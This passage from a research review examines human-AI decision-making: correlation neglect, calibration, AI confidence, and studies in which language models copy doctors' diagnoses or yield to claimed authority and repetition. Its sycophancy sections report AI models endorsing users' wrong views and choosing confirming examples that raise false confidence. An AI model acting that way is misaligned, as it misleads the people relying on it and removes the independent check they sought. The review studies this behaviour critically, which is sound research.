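A study of quiz questions found much less overlap. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) extended the model of Amin and colleagues to yes/no decisions and added a measure of how much weight people give the AI. They applied the extended model to ChatBench, a dataset in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions first alone and then with help from either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both released in 2024. The estimated overlap was 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. It also varied by subject, from about 0.20 in mathematics to 0.04 in physics and roughly zero in moral reasoning.

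The workers gave the AI about 0.29 of the weight it deserved, close to the figure for the radiologists. This lowered their accuracy with the stronger model, GPT-4o, which was right on 88.4% of the questions alone, while the workers using it were right on 85.1%. When a worker's first answer differed from GPT-4o's, the worker followed GPT-4o about 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the model's record on that question. The rule followed GPT-4o in about 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy to 87.7%. With Llama, the same rule did 1.4 percentage points worse than the workers, who could read and judge the model's reasoning.

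Low trust does have one advantage, because it limits the damage from double counting. In the model used by Kong and colleagues, advice can make a person who ignores overlap entirely less accurate only if

$$\lambda > 1 - \frac{\beta}{2}$$

where $\beta$ is the weight the person gives the AI. At full weight the threshold is 1/2, as in the earlier model. At the workers' weight it is about 0.86, far above any overlap in the data.

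The two studies reach different conclusions about correlation neglect. Kong and colleagues reject the hypothesis that the workers ignored overlap completely, whereas complete neglect fitted the radiologists best. But there was so little overlap in the quiz data that we can't tell precisely how aware of it the workers were. The radiologists and their software used the same image, so neglect had more opportunity to affect the results. It is probably a bigger problem wherever an AI works from the same material as its user. The quiz figures are also based on how often each model answered a question correctly over repeated attempts, so they would not reflect an AI changing its answer to match the worker's.

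### Knowing whom to believe

To allow for overlap, a person needs some knowledge of how the AI's answers relate to the truth and to their own answers. Byun and Wilder point out that the relation to their own answers is easier to learn. A scientist can ask a language model for forecasts of a hundred experiments and compare them with their own in an afternoon, but has to run the experiments to find out which forecasts were right.

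Their guarantee of a gain from an AI of unknown accuracy rests on an exact condition. Let $h$ be the person's own best forecast, $a$ the AI's forecast and $\theta$ the truth. With some rearrangement, the condition for safely giving the AI some positive weight is

$$\text{Cov}(a, \theta) > \text{Cov}(a, h)$$

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how strongly two quantities vary together. The inequality has to hold even for the least accurate AI that the person considers possible. The right-hand side is a form of agreement, which anyone can measure by comparing forecasts. The left-hand side requires ground truth. So the more closely an AI's forecasts follow the person's, the more closely they must also follow the truth before the person can rely on them to help. If the AI copies the person, the two sides are equal and the condition fails.

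Without ground truth, a human and an AI can't count on improving their answers by following whoever is more confident. Under the no-free-lunch theorem of Peng and colleagues, this rule can be less accurate than either party alone, even if both are calibrated. The theorem is only about accuracy, meaning the share of answers that are right, and it places no limits on the kind of cases.

The proof shows how to construct a set of bad cases for any fixed rule that doesn't essentially always follow the same party. For the rule "average the two probabilities", the method gives these 64 cases:

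| Number of cases | Correct answer | Human's probability of "yes" | AI's probability of "yes" | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | No | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| 27 | Yes | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| 2 | Yes | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | No | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| 27 | Yes | 100% | 90% | 95% |
| 2 | Yes | 40% | 100% | 70% |

Both parties are calibrated. For example, the human gives "yes" a 90% probability on 30 cases, and "yes" is correct on 27 of them. Each party favors the correct answer on 59 of the 64 cases. The average of their estimates does so on only 58, because it favors "yes" on all six cases where the correct answer is "no". Following the more confident party also gives 58. The human and the AI favor different answers on ten cases, and each rule gets only four of these right.

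Someone with records of similar cases could get all 64 right, because they would notice that the correct answer is always "no" when one party gives 90% and the other gives 40%. Learning-to-defer methods use such records to decide who should handle each new case.

Another remedy changes the AI's probabilities instead of the rule. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) shows that a combination of human and AI predictions may not be calibrated, and discusses making the AI "human-aware" by calibrating it against the human's predictions as well. In the 64 cases, the AI's 40% would become 0% when the human says 90%, and 100% when the human is certain. This remedy also requires records of both sets of predictions and of what was true in each case.

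The theorem applies to fewer cases than its name suggests. If the score is squared error, averaging the two parties' probabilities can never do worse than the less accurate party. On the 64 cases, averaging gives a total squared error of 3.03, compared with 3.90 for either party alone. The theorem also does not obviously extend to questions with more than two possible answers, or to methods that narrow the options without choosing one. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes such a method, in which a person and an AI jointly produce a set of answers that should include the right one. In its tests, the joint sets were better than those either produced alone.

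### Confidence that separates right from wrong answers

If an AI reports the same confidence on every case, its confidence can't help a person decide which answers to reject, even if it is calibrated. Metacognitive sensitivity is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means the confidence is uninformative, and 1 means it separates right from wrong answers perfectly.

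Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested how an AI's metacognitive sensitivity affected the decisions of 110 people. Participants watched three-second animations of moving dots and chose the most common of four colours. They then saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their own answer. After each of the 100 trials, they learned which colour was correct. Each participant worked with one of five AIs, whose accuracy and sensitivity the researchers had set in advance.

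| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | Participants' accuracy before advice | Participants' accuracy after advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

Participants whose AI had uninformative confidence did about as well as they would have by always following it. Those with an equally accurate AI whose confidence was highly informative scored 11 percentage points higher.

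The AI with 55% accuracy was slightly less accurate than the participants it advised, yet their accuracy rose by 21 points to 78%. If its errors were independent of theirs, the pair could have reached at most about 81%, and participants must have chosen correctly in about 95% of the cases where only one of them was right. This AI would have ranked last of the five on accuracy, and probably also on agreement with the participants' first answers.

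The result depends on people having a reasonable alternative to the AI's answer. Li and Steyvers note that someone who is only guessing should follow the AI every time, so the AI's sensitivity makes no difference to that person.

The conditions were also unusually favourable. Participants saw the correct answer within seconds, a hundred times in a row, so they could learn how reliable the AI's confidence was. A radiologist may wait years for the same feedback. Developers also can't set a real model's sensitivity at will, although it often improves with accuracy. Across 102 variants of older open language models, Li and Steyvers found a correlation of 0.84 between sensitivity and accuracy on a reading-comprehension test.

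## Do AI systems copy the people they work with?

Some do, even when instructed to reason independently. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) asked 70 US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, to use a customised version of GPT-4 to diagnose written cases based on real patients. Each doctor had an hour for up to six cases. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against, then chose a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from scored it on a 19-point scale.

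The trial randomly assigned sessions of up to five doctors to one of two groups. In the AI-first group, 27 doctors pasted the case into the system and saw its analysis before writing their own. In the AI-second group, 43 doctors first answered with conventional resources such as Google and medical reference sites. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its analysis, and kept or revised their answers.

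Doctors averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI came second and 85% when it came first. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. The AI alone averaged 87%, with a median of about 90%, so neither group of doctors who used it did better than the AI alone.

The system was prompted to complete its own analysis before considering the doctor's. The transcripts suggested that it often didn't, so Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases after the trial, 29 from each group. They took the diagnoses that AI-second doctors had written before seeing any AI output and looked for them in the AI's own list of five. All three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared on that list in 48% of AI-second cases, but in only 3% of AI-first cases, where the system had seen no doctor's answers. The figures for next steps were 52% and 24%.

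The 3% is the baseline, the rate at which the lists would have matched anyway. If the AI had copied the doctor's list in a random share of cases and worked independently in the rest, that share would be about 46%, close to the middle column of the 100-case table.

This is not quite a copying rate, because the AI's list had room for two more diagnoses, so it could include the doctor's three and still rank its own diagnosis first. GPT-4o did the matching, and it may have found matches more easily where the AI had repeated the doctor's wording. The 58 cases also came from only two of the six vignettes. Even so, the difference between 14 cases out of 29 and one out of 29 is too large to put down to chance, though the gap for next steps is less certain.

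The check doesn't show whether copying made the AI's answers worse. Everett and colleagues calculated the AI's solo score of 87% from the AI-first group, where it had nothing to copy. The AI may have scored differently with the 43 doctors in the other group.

### Who is speaking, and what they say

Models newer than GPT-4 also change their answers to match a doctor's. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Qwen3.7-plus and Claude Sonnet 5 on 308 multiple-choice questions about clinical cases. It kept each case the same, varied the accompanying opinion, and measured how often a right opinion corrected a model's error and how often a wrong one replaced a correct answer.

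All three models switched to a domain specialist's answer more often than to a medical student's. When GPT-4o's own answer differed from the other person's, it switched 2.0% of the time for a student and 12.8% for a specialist. The rates were 3.5% and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 5, and 3.1% and only 5.8% for Qwen3.7-plus. A correct answer from a specialist raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 8.8. The same correct answer from a medical student lowered their accuracy by 3.2 and 4.2 points, respectively.

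A claimed track record had a larger effect. Before each case, the prompt described nine earlier ones and stated how many the physician and the model had each got right. The models never saw those nine cases. In the table, "corrected" is the share of a model's wrong answers that it changed to the physician's right answer, and "misled" is the share of its right answers that it changed to the physician's wrong answer.

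| Physician's claimed record | GPT-4o: corrected / misled | Qwen3.7-plus: corrected / misled | Claude Sonnet 5: corrected / misled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 9 right | 3.4% / 0.6% | 6.5% / 0.4% | 18.6% / 1.1% |
| No record given | 22.7% / 3.1% | 29.9% / 3.1% | 32.2% / 1.6% |
| 6 of 9 right | 17.0% / 3.9% | 20.8% / 1.9% | 32.2% / 2.5% |
| 9 of 9 right | 59.1% / 12.0% | 32.5% / 4.8% | 69.5% / 11.1% |

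The corrected figures are much higher than the misled ones, but they apply to fewer cases, because the models answered 71% to 81% of the questions correctly on their own. The catch rate fell when a physician with a perfect record gave a wrong answer. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 71.4% with no opinion to 61.6%, and Claude Sonnet 5's dropped from 80.8% to 72.2%. False alarms also fell. GPT-4o was wrong on 28.6% of questions when it heard no opinion, but on 12.0% when the physician was right. The 100-case example had the same trade-off between catching errors and avoiding false alarms.

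A physician's reasoning changed GPT-4o's answers far more than a physician's rank did. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o write an argument for each wrong option as if it were correct, and later presented that argument to it as a physician's view. GPT-4o gave up 31.2% of its correct answers after seeing these fabricated arguments, compared with 1.2% when the physician only named the wrong option. When the physician gave the right answer, GPT-4o corrected 93.5% of its errors with a genuine explanation and 19.6% without one. Adding a claim of authority to the reasoning raised the share of correct answers it gave up from 31.2% to 38.7%, and the share of errors it corrected from 93.5% to 97.8%. The paper reports this test only for GPT-4o.

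The content of the argument evidently made some difference, since genuine reasoning was about three times as persuasive as fabricated reasoning. But part of that gap may come from differences between the cases, because GPT-4o was probably less confident in its wrong answers, and it changed them more readily even when the physician gave no reasons.

The models also abandoned correct answers more often when more physicians disagreed. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 2.8% of the time when one physician disagreed and 39.8% of the time when three did. The rate rose from 2.6% to 28.5% for Qwen3.7-plus and from zero to 9.7% for GPT-4o. The physicians proposed no alternative diagnosis in these tests, so the models weren't copying one. One sentence stating that current guidelines supported the original answer reduced the effect to below 1% in all three models, although none of them checked the guideline.

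### The same wrong diagnosis from clinicians and from neighbours

Multiple-choice questions limit a model's answers, and doctors asking for a second opinion seldom supply a list of options. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,035 cases without options. Each model received the findings over several turns and gave a diagnosis. It was then given a wrong diagnosis, either from "several experienced clinicians" who had independently reviewed the case or from neighbours with no medical training. The model could change its answer, keep it or abstain.

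| Model | Accuracy with no advice | After neighbours' wrong advice | After clinicians' wrong advice | Newly wrong answers that matched the clinicians' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 72.9% | 72.8% | 58.7% | 87.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 56.2% | 54.9% | 50.2% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.6% | 43.8% | 37.8% | 73.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 61.4% | 61.8% | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 44.7% | 40.6% | 20.9% | 90.6% |
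| Med42-70B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 20.1% | 95.6% |
| Med42-8B | 46.2% | 42.3% | 7.7% | 96.4% |

Because the advice was always wrong, accuracy after it also measures how often a model caught the error. Advice from neighbours barely changed this rate, but advice from clinicians lowered it in every model, and Med42-8B caught only about one in thirteen of the clinicians' errors. The last column covers cases in which a model had the right diagnosis before the clinicians' advice and a wrong one afterwards. In six of the seven models, most of these new errors matched the clinicians' diagnosis. GPT-5-mini replaced 116 correct diagnoses with wrong ones and abstained on another 43.

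The four models built for medicine, MedGemma and Med42, lost the most. Medical training material may have taught them to defer to clinicians, but Fang and colleagues did not compare the same model before and after medical training, so other differences between the models could explain the larger losses.

The two messages differed in more than the source. The clinicians were described as having reviewed the case independently and "concluded" their answer, while the neighbours only thought it. Fang and colleagues therefore ran a control with GPT-5-mini that kept the earlier conversation and the wording the same and changed only the description of the source. Accuracy was 64.9% after the clinicians' advice and 71.8% after the neighbours'. The source alone accounts for a gap of about seven points in this model, roughly half the gap in the main comparison. Nobody ran this control on the other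 six models, so their larger gaps probably overstate how much the source matters.

A small test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a similar result. The model was right on 84% of 50 cases without advice, 76% after the neighbours' advice and 68% after the clinicians' advice, though the last two figures differ by only four cases. Outside medicine, *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that language models gave more weight to answers credited to human experts than to those credited to friends or other language models. This held for factual, reasoning and moral questions.

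### When the user's errors come back as advice

In these experiments, the human opinions came from a script. In real collaboration, the person who gives an opinion also reads the reply, so they can mistake the AI's repetition of their own error for confirmation. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for an AI's tendency to endorse a user's view more than the evidence supports.

Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, asked 60 people to rank items by importance in survival problems, first alone and then again after discussing them with GPT-4o. On average, a participant's first ranking contained about two items that experts would not have chosen. For each additional such item, GPT-4o's recommendations contained an average of 0.26 more items that experts would not have chosen. The larger the share of a participant's errors that GPT-4o repeated,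 the worse the final ranking.

The study has no answers that GPT-4o gave without seeing the user's ranking, so some of the shared errors may occur because certain items look useful to both people and language models. But training half of the participants to prompt more critically, for example by leaving out their own assumptions, did change GPT-4o's replies. The odds that it put a wrong item in the same position as the user were about three-quarters lower for this group than for the other half, who learned general prompting techniques. The overall share of errors it repeated did not detectably change, so participants had apparently learned to stop GPT-4o from reproducing their rankings exactly, but not from picking up their mistakes.

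*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared more and less sycophantic versions of a chatbot that helped novices debug machine-learning programs. Novices with the highly sycophantic version relied on it too much and did poorly on the task.

An AI can also increase a person's confidence in a wrong idea without stating anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, describe how this could happen even to a perfectly rational user. Suppose the user has seen some data $d_0$ and states a hypothesis $h^*$. A neutral AI would reply with an example drawn from the real world. A sycophantic one replies with an example $d_1$ chosen to fit $h^*$, and the user takes it for a neutral one. If users state each hypothesis as often as they believe it, then averaged over all of them

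$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\right] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

The left side is the average belief in any hypothesis $h$ after the example, and the right side is the belief before it. Users as a group learn nothing, but each user tends to become more confident in whatever they happened to say.

Suppose someone is guessing the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. They give a 70% chance to "even numbers that go up by two" and 30% to "any even numbers". Under the second rule, only one sequence in ten goes up by two. They tell a sycophantic AI their first guess, it replies with 8-10-12, and their confidence in that guess rises to about 96%. This would be correct if the AI had picked the sequence without regard to their guess. But the AI chose the sequence to fit the guess, so it would have shown them something similar whichever rule was true.

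Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and GPT-5.1. Over three rounds, participants stated a rule, rated their confidence and received a new sequence of three numbers. The true rule was that all three numbers were even.

| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (100-point scale) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random from sequences that fit the true rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
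| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1's default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Every sequence in the first three groups fitted the true rule, so these groups differed only in which true examples people saw. GPT-5.1 without special instructions had about the same effect as GPT-5.1 instructed to confirm. More people dropped out of the random group before the end, but not nearly enough to explain a fivefold difference in discovery. The puzzle is artificial and nothing depended on the answer, so the effect might be weaker or stronger for beliefs people care about.

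### Why users do not notice

A user who asks for a second opinion normally sees only one reply. To recognise copying, they would need to compare it with what the AI would have said without their opinion. Most participants in *Invisible Saboteurs* did not notice the sycophancy. The doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues had no obvious reason for suspicion either. In the AI-second group, 98% enjoyed working with the tool, 95% found the collaboration valuable and 97% said that its recommendations made them more confident in their list of diagnoses.

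People also tend to rate agreeable AI more highly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared advice from 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, with human advice. When users asked for personal advice, the models endorsed their actions 47% more often than people did. The researchers then had 1,604 participants either read an AI's verdict on someone else's quarrel or discuss one of their own with a version of GPT-4o.

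Participants who got the sycophantic version became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. They still rated its responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. They called it "objective" or "fair" about as often as other participants used those words for the version that disagreed with them.

The comparison may exaggerate the appeal of agreement. In the live conversations, the other version of GPT-4o had instructions to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. People may have preferred the sycophantic version partly because the alternative was hostile, and an even-handed adviser might have done better.

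*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four assistants made by giving GPT-5.4-mini different instructions. The "objective" one was told to judge claims on their merits while staying respectful, two were told to be sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. All four scored 53% or 54% on a test of general knowledge, so a developer who tested only with neutral questions would have seen almost no difference between them. On another set of questions, a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong or different answer. The objective assistant finished with 81.9% right, the unmodified one with 59.6% and the most sycophantic one with 8.7%.

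In a separate experiment, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four assistants. On five-point scales, the objective assistant scored 3.73 for trust and 3.76 for satisfaction, against 4.26 and 4.41 for the unmodified model. It also scored lower for respect than any other version. The two sycophantic assistants did no better than the unmodified model, which already agreed with users' stated views on at least 72% of items in three sets of opinion questions.

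Naveed and Fain can't say whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the assistant expressed it, because their instructions changed both. They also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so the results don't show that people knowingly chose wrong answers. When another 198 people used the assistants for feedback on emails, the final drafts were about equally good for all four assistants.

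User ratings are a poor way to detect copying if they go up when the AI agrees. They may even encourage copying, because developers train chatbots partly on people's preferences between responses. If people prefer agreement, training will reward it.

### When is it rational to defer?

An opinion can be good evidence. A doctor who has examined a patient knows things the written case leaves out, and an AI that ignored the doctor's view would lose that information. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) makes the strongest version of this argument. Models defer similarly when the same claim comes from someone other than the user, and they defer more when the claim has better support or a more reliable source. The paper concludes that much apparent sycophancy is part of how models generally revise their answers when they get new information.

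That makes deference look more reasonable, but it doesn't restore the second opinion. Suppose a specialist is right on 90% of yes/no cases and an AI on 80%, with independent errors. When they disagree, the specialist is right with probability

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} = 0.69$$

To maximize its accuracy, an AI should therefore adopt the specialist's answer every time. Its accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, and agreement rises from 74% to 100%. But the catch rate falls from 80% to zero, and the specialist learns nothing from the AI.

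The advice would still have some value if the AI's confidence fell whenever its own analysis disagreed, in this example from 97% to 69%. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, when a domain specialist gave an answer without reasons, GPT-4o's average confidence was 90.8 out of 100 for right decisions and 89.9 for wrong ones, a difference too small for a doctor to use.

An AI updates on an opinion, rather than copying it, if its own analysis still affects the answer. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) defines a sycophantic response as one that reports the user's view regardless of the model's own signal. The probability of such a response plays the same role as the copying rate $c$. An AI that updates combines the opinion with its own evidence, giving the opinion more weight when its source is more reliable. It should not shift its answer when someone merely repeats themselves,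 and it should treat the user's opinion like anyone else's of equal quality.

Some of the results above pass this test. If a physician has been right all nine times and the model wrong all nine times, a simple estimate gives the physician about a 91% chance of being right next time. Someone who believed that record would nearly always follow the physician. GPT-4o did so in 18.8% of disagreements, Claude Sonnet 5 in 16.6% and Qwen3.7-plus in 9.0%. By this standard the models deferred too little, although there may be good reason for a model to discount a record that anyone could type into a prompt.

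The main results from Fang and colleagues are similarly ambiguous. When several experienced clinicians independently reach the same diagnosis, their agreement is strong evidence, and Med42-8B was right on fewer than half of the cases by itself, so deferring to the clinicians would usually be sensible. Deferring lowered accuracy here because the experimenters made the clinicians wrong every time. The drop shows how much weight the models gave to the clinicians, but it can't establish that this was too much.

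Other results are hard to explain as rational updating. Zhu and colleagues repeated the same objection to GPT-4o's correct answers for ten turns. Repetition adds no evidence, yet plain disagreement made GPT-4o change 22.7% of these answers at least once, usually only briefly. It changed only 8.3% when the person objecting claimed to be a senior physician, whose objection should count for more than an anonymous one. GPT-4o also followed wrong answers from a US physician slightly more often than the same answers from a physician from Cameroon (10.9% vs. 8.4%).

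In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) designed a way to measure how much of a shift in a model's answer comes from pleasing the user. They ask the model for the probability of an outcome three times: with no opinion, with an unnamed third party's opinion, and with the same opinion from the user. A model could reasonably change its estimate between the first and second, but any further change between the second and third is a response to the user in particular. They also ask the model how likely the evidence would be if the outcome were true and if it were false, and use Bayes' rule to work out what it should have concluded. Neither measure requires ground truth.

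Atwell and colleagues found clear signs of sycophancy in multiple language models across three tasks: forecasting how conversations would end, making moral judgements and judging cultural acceptability. Sycophancy generally increased errors in models that already reacted too strongly to evidence, but sometimes reduced them by accident in models that reacted too weakly. The first measure assumes that the user is no better informed than the third party, which is reasonable for these tasks but would not hold for a doctor who had just examined the patient.

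A test that only counts changed answers can't make these distinctions. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of moral reasoning in eight models, criticises tests in which one user pushes in one direction and every change counts as giving in. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) examines how a model's willingness to switch answers relates to its uncertainty, and compares neutral, assertive and authoritative suggestions of the same wrong answer.

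Training models to resist users would have drawbacks too. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* warns that such training could make them less responsive to context in general, though it also accepts that a user's assertion can influence a model more than it should. GPT-4o can already hold on to wrong answers. When Zhu and colleagues showed it one of its own wrong answers beside a physician's right one, with both labelled, it kept its own about 70% of the time.

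An AI can form an independent opinion and still take the person's into account if it answers twice, once before it sees the person's opinion and once after. Everett and colleagues asked their system to do something close to this. In the AI-first group, the system's first analysis was independent because the doctor had not yet typed an answer. In the AI-second group, the message already contained the doctor's answers when the system began the analysis that was meant to be independent.

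## What happens to accuracy when people follow AI advice more often?

When people follow an AI's advice more often, their accuracy tends to move towards the AI's. If the AI is more accurate than they are, they can improve a lot without getting any better at telling good advice from bad. But a person who copies the AI no longer catches its errors, and the same problem occurs in reverse when an AI copies its user.

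### Following and overriding

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out how far a person's accuracy depends on the share of advice they follow. Their framework covers yes/no decisions in which someone sees an AI's recommendation and either adheres to it or overrides it. There are four possible outcomes:

| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
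| Person follows the AI | Correct adherence: final decision right | Wrong adherence: final decision wrong |
| Person overrides the AI | Wrong override: final decision wrong | Correct override: final decision right |

Suppose an AI gives ten recommendations, seven of them right, and a person follows seven of the ten. The person's accuracy depends on which seven they follow.

| Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations overridden | Final accuracy |
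| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 0 | 3 | 100% |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 80% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 40% |

The person and the AI agree on 70% of cases in every row, so the agreement rate can't distinguish a perfect reviewer from one who does worse than a coin toss. If $a$ is the AI's accuracy and $A$ is the share of its advice that the person follows, the general limits are

$$|A + a - 1| \;\le\; \text{final accuracy} \;\le\; 1 - |A - a|$$

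A person with no ability to tell good advice from bad would follow the same share of right and wrong recommendations. On average, their accuracy would be

$$A\,a + (1-A)(1-a)$$

For an AI that is right 70% of the time, the two formulas give these figures:

| Share of advice followed | Lowest possible accuracy | Accuracy with no ability to tell good advice from bad | Highest possible accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
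| 20% | 10% | 38% | 50% |
| 50% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 70% | 40% | 58% | 100% |
| 90% | 60% | 66% | 80% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

### Higher accuracy without better judgement

In the column for people who can't judge the AI's advice, accuracy rises from 50% to 66% as the share of advice they follow rises from 50% to 90%. Someone who decides every case by tossing a coin, for example, matches the AI half the time and is right half the time. After a training session that praises the AI, they copy its answer on 80% of cases and toss a coin for the rest, so they follow 90% of its advice and are right 66% of the time. An evaluation based on accuracy would show a gain of 16 points, even though the person's judgement is as bad as before and the AI alone would score 70%.

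Schoeffer and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which two kinds of explanation both raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first, people follow only 30% of the AI's advice but override every wrong recommendation. With the second, they follow 90% of the advice, including every wrong recommendation. If a study reported only accuracy, the two explanations would look equally good.

They also applied the framework to published experiments. In one, participants who saw explanations of the AI's advice followed 85.9% of it and were right 61.5% of the time, while the AI alone was right about 67% of the time. Someone who overrode the same share of advice at random would have been right about 62% of the time. In another experiment, participants without explanations followed only 59.6% of the advice from a weaker AI. They were right 59.5% of the time, compared with 57.1% for the AI alone and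 about 51% for someone overriding at random at that rate. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but the group that followed its AI's advice much less often was more accurate than its AI, while the other group was less accurate.

A small sample can make a poor reviewer look useful. If an AI is right on seven of ten cases and a person follows it on seven chosen at random, the person has an 18% chance of scoring higher than the AI. A larger sample doesn't always solve the problem. If the AI is right on 60 of 100 cases and the person follows it on 95 chosen at random, the chance is still 31%, because the result depends on only five overrides.

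### What the switch fraction adds

In this framework, the share of advice followed is the fraction of cases in which the person and the AI agree, including those in which the person would have given the same answer anyway. In *Why not both?* (2023), participants rated their reliance on a model below 3 on a seven-point scale in 29% of the trials where they agreed with it, which suggests that they had mostly used their own judgement in those trials.

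The switch fraction leaves these cases out by counting only initial disagreements. If $m$ is the share of first answers that already matched the AI's and $f$ is the switch fraction, and people keep any answer the AI agrees with, then

$$\text{agreement fraction} = m + (1-m)f$$

Suppose two doctors both end up agreeing with an AI on 85% of cases. Before seeing its advice, the first agreed on 70% of cases, then switched in half of the disagreements. The second agreed on 40% and switched in three-quarters of them. The first doctor therefore changed 15 of every 100 answers, and the second changed 45. Measuring this requires a record of each doctor's answer before they saw the AI's, which many workplaces don't keep.

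The switch fraction measures how much the advice influenced people, but not whether that influence was good. In a lie-detection experiment, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) gave participants advice from a low-, medium- or high-quality AI. Participants who didn't know the AI's quality switched 22%, 24% and 25% of the time, with no meaningful difference. When participants knew the quality, they switched less often with the low- and medium-quality AIs and about as often with the high-quality one.

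*Adjust for Trust* (2025) therefore also reports over-reliance as the share of wrong advice that people switched to and under-reliance as the share of correct advice they didn't switch to.

Both the agreement fraction and the switch fraction require the advice to be a single answer. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model may argue for two options, or a user may accept its argument but reject its recommendation. In a long conversation, the model can also influence how the user frames the question before it gives an answer.

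### Physicians with cited advice

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering alone, the physicians saw the answer from CORA, a system that looks up medical sources and cites them, running on the open-weight model Llama-4 Scout. They rated whether each citation supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. The researchers recorded the physicians' first answers, CORA's advice and the correct answers.

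The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one of the 46 did worse with CORA than without it. The published counts also allow a comparison with CORA alone:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician's first answer right | 473 | 48 |
| Physician's first answer wrong | 171 | 44 |

CORA was right on 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the physicians would have done better by following it every time. At least one of the two was right on 692, so the highest accuracy possible from choosing between their answers was 94%. In the 219 cases where only one was right, the physicians' final answer was right in 141 (64%), while always following CORA would have been right in 78%.

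Automation bias is a tendency to accept an automated system's advice without properly weighing it against other evidence. In an extreme case, people would accept nearly all advice, right or wrong, but these physicians were more selective. When they were initially wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer 64% of the time, a share Chanda and colleagues call relative AI reliance. When they were initially right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer 65% of the time (relative self-reliance). Both figures depended heavily on whether the physician thought a citation supported CORA's answer.

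| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted CORA's right answer | Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Chanda and colleagues see the drop from 92% to 35% as a safety risk. The drop is based on only 48 decisions, and the citations may not have caused all of it. Wrong answers that seem to have support are probably more plausible in the first place. A physician already inclined to accept an answer may also rate its sources more generously, despite instructions to rate the two separately.

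The physicians lost more accuracy by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. They failed to adopt CORA's right answer 61 times and gave up their own right answer for wrong advice 17 times. They resisted 92% of the wrong advice but also rejected two-thirds of the right advice. Following CORA would have been more accurate even when the physicians saw no support in its citations. In 75 of those cases, only CORA or only the physician was initially right. CORA was right in 50 of them, while the physicians' final answers were right in 40.

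The two kinds of mistake may not be equally serious, however. A physician who rejects right advice makes an error they would have made without the AI, while one who abandons a right answer to follow wrong advice makes a new error that the AI caused.

### Nurses and misleading predictions

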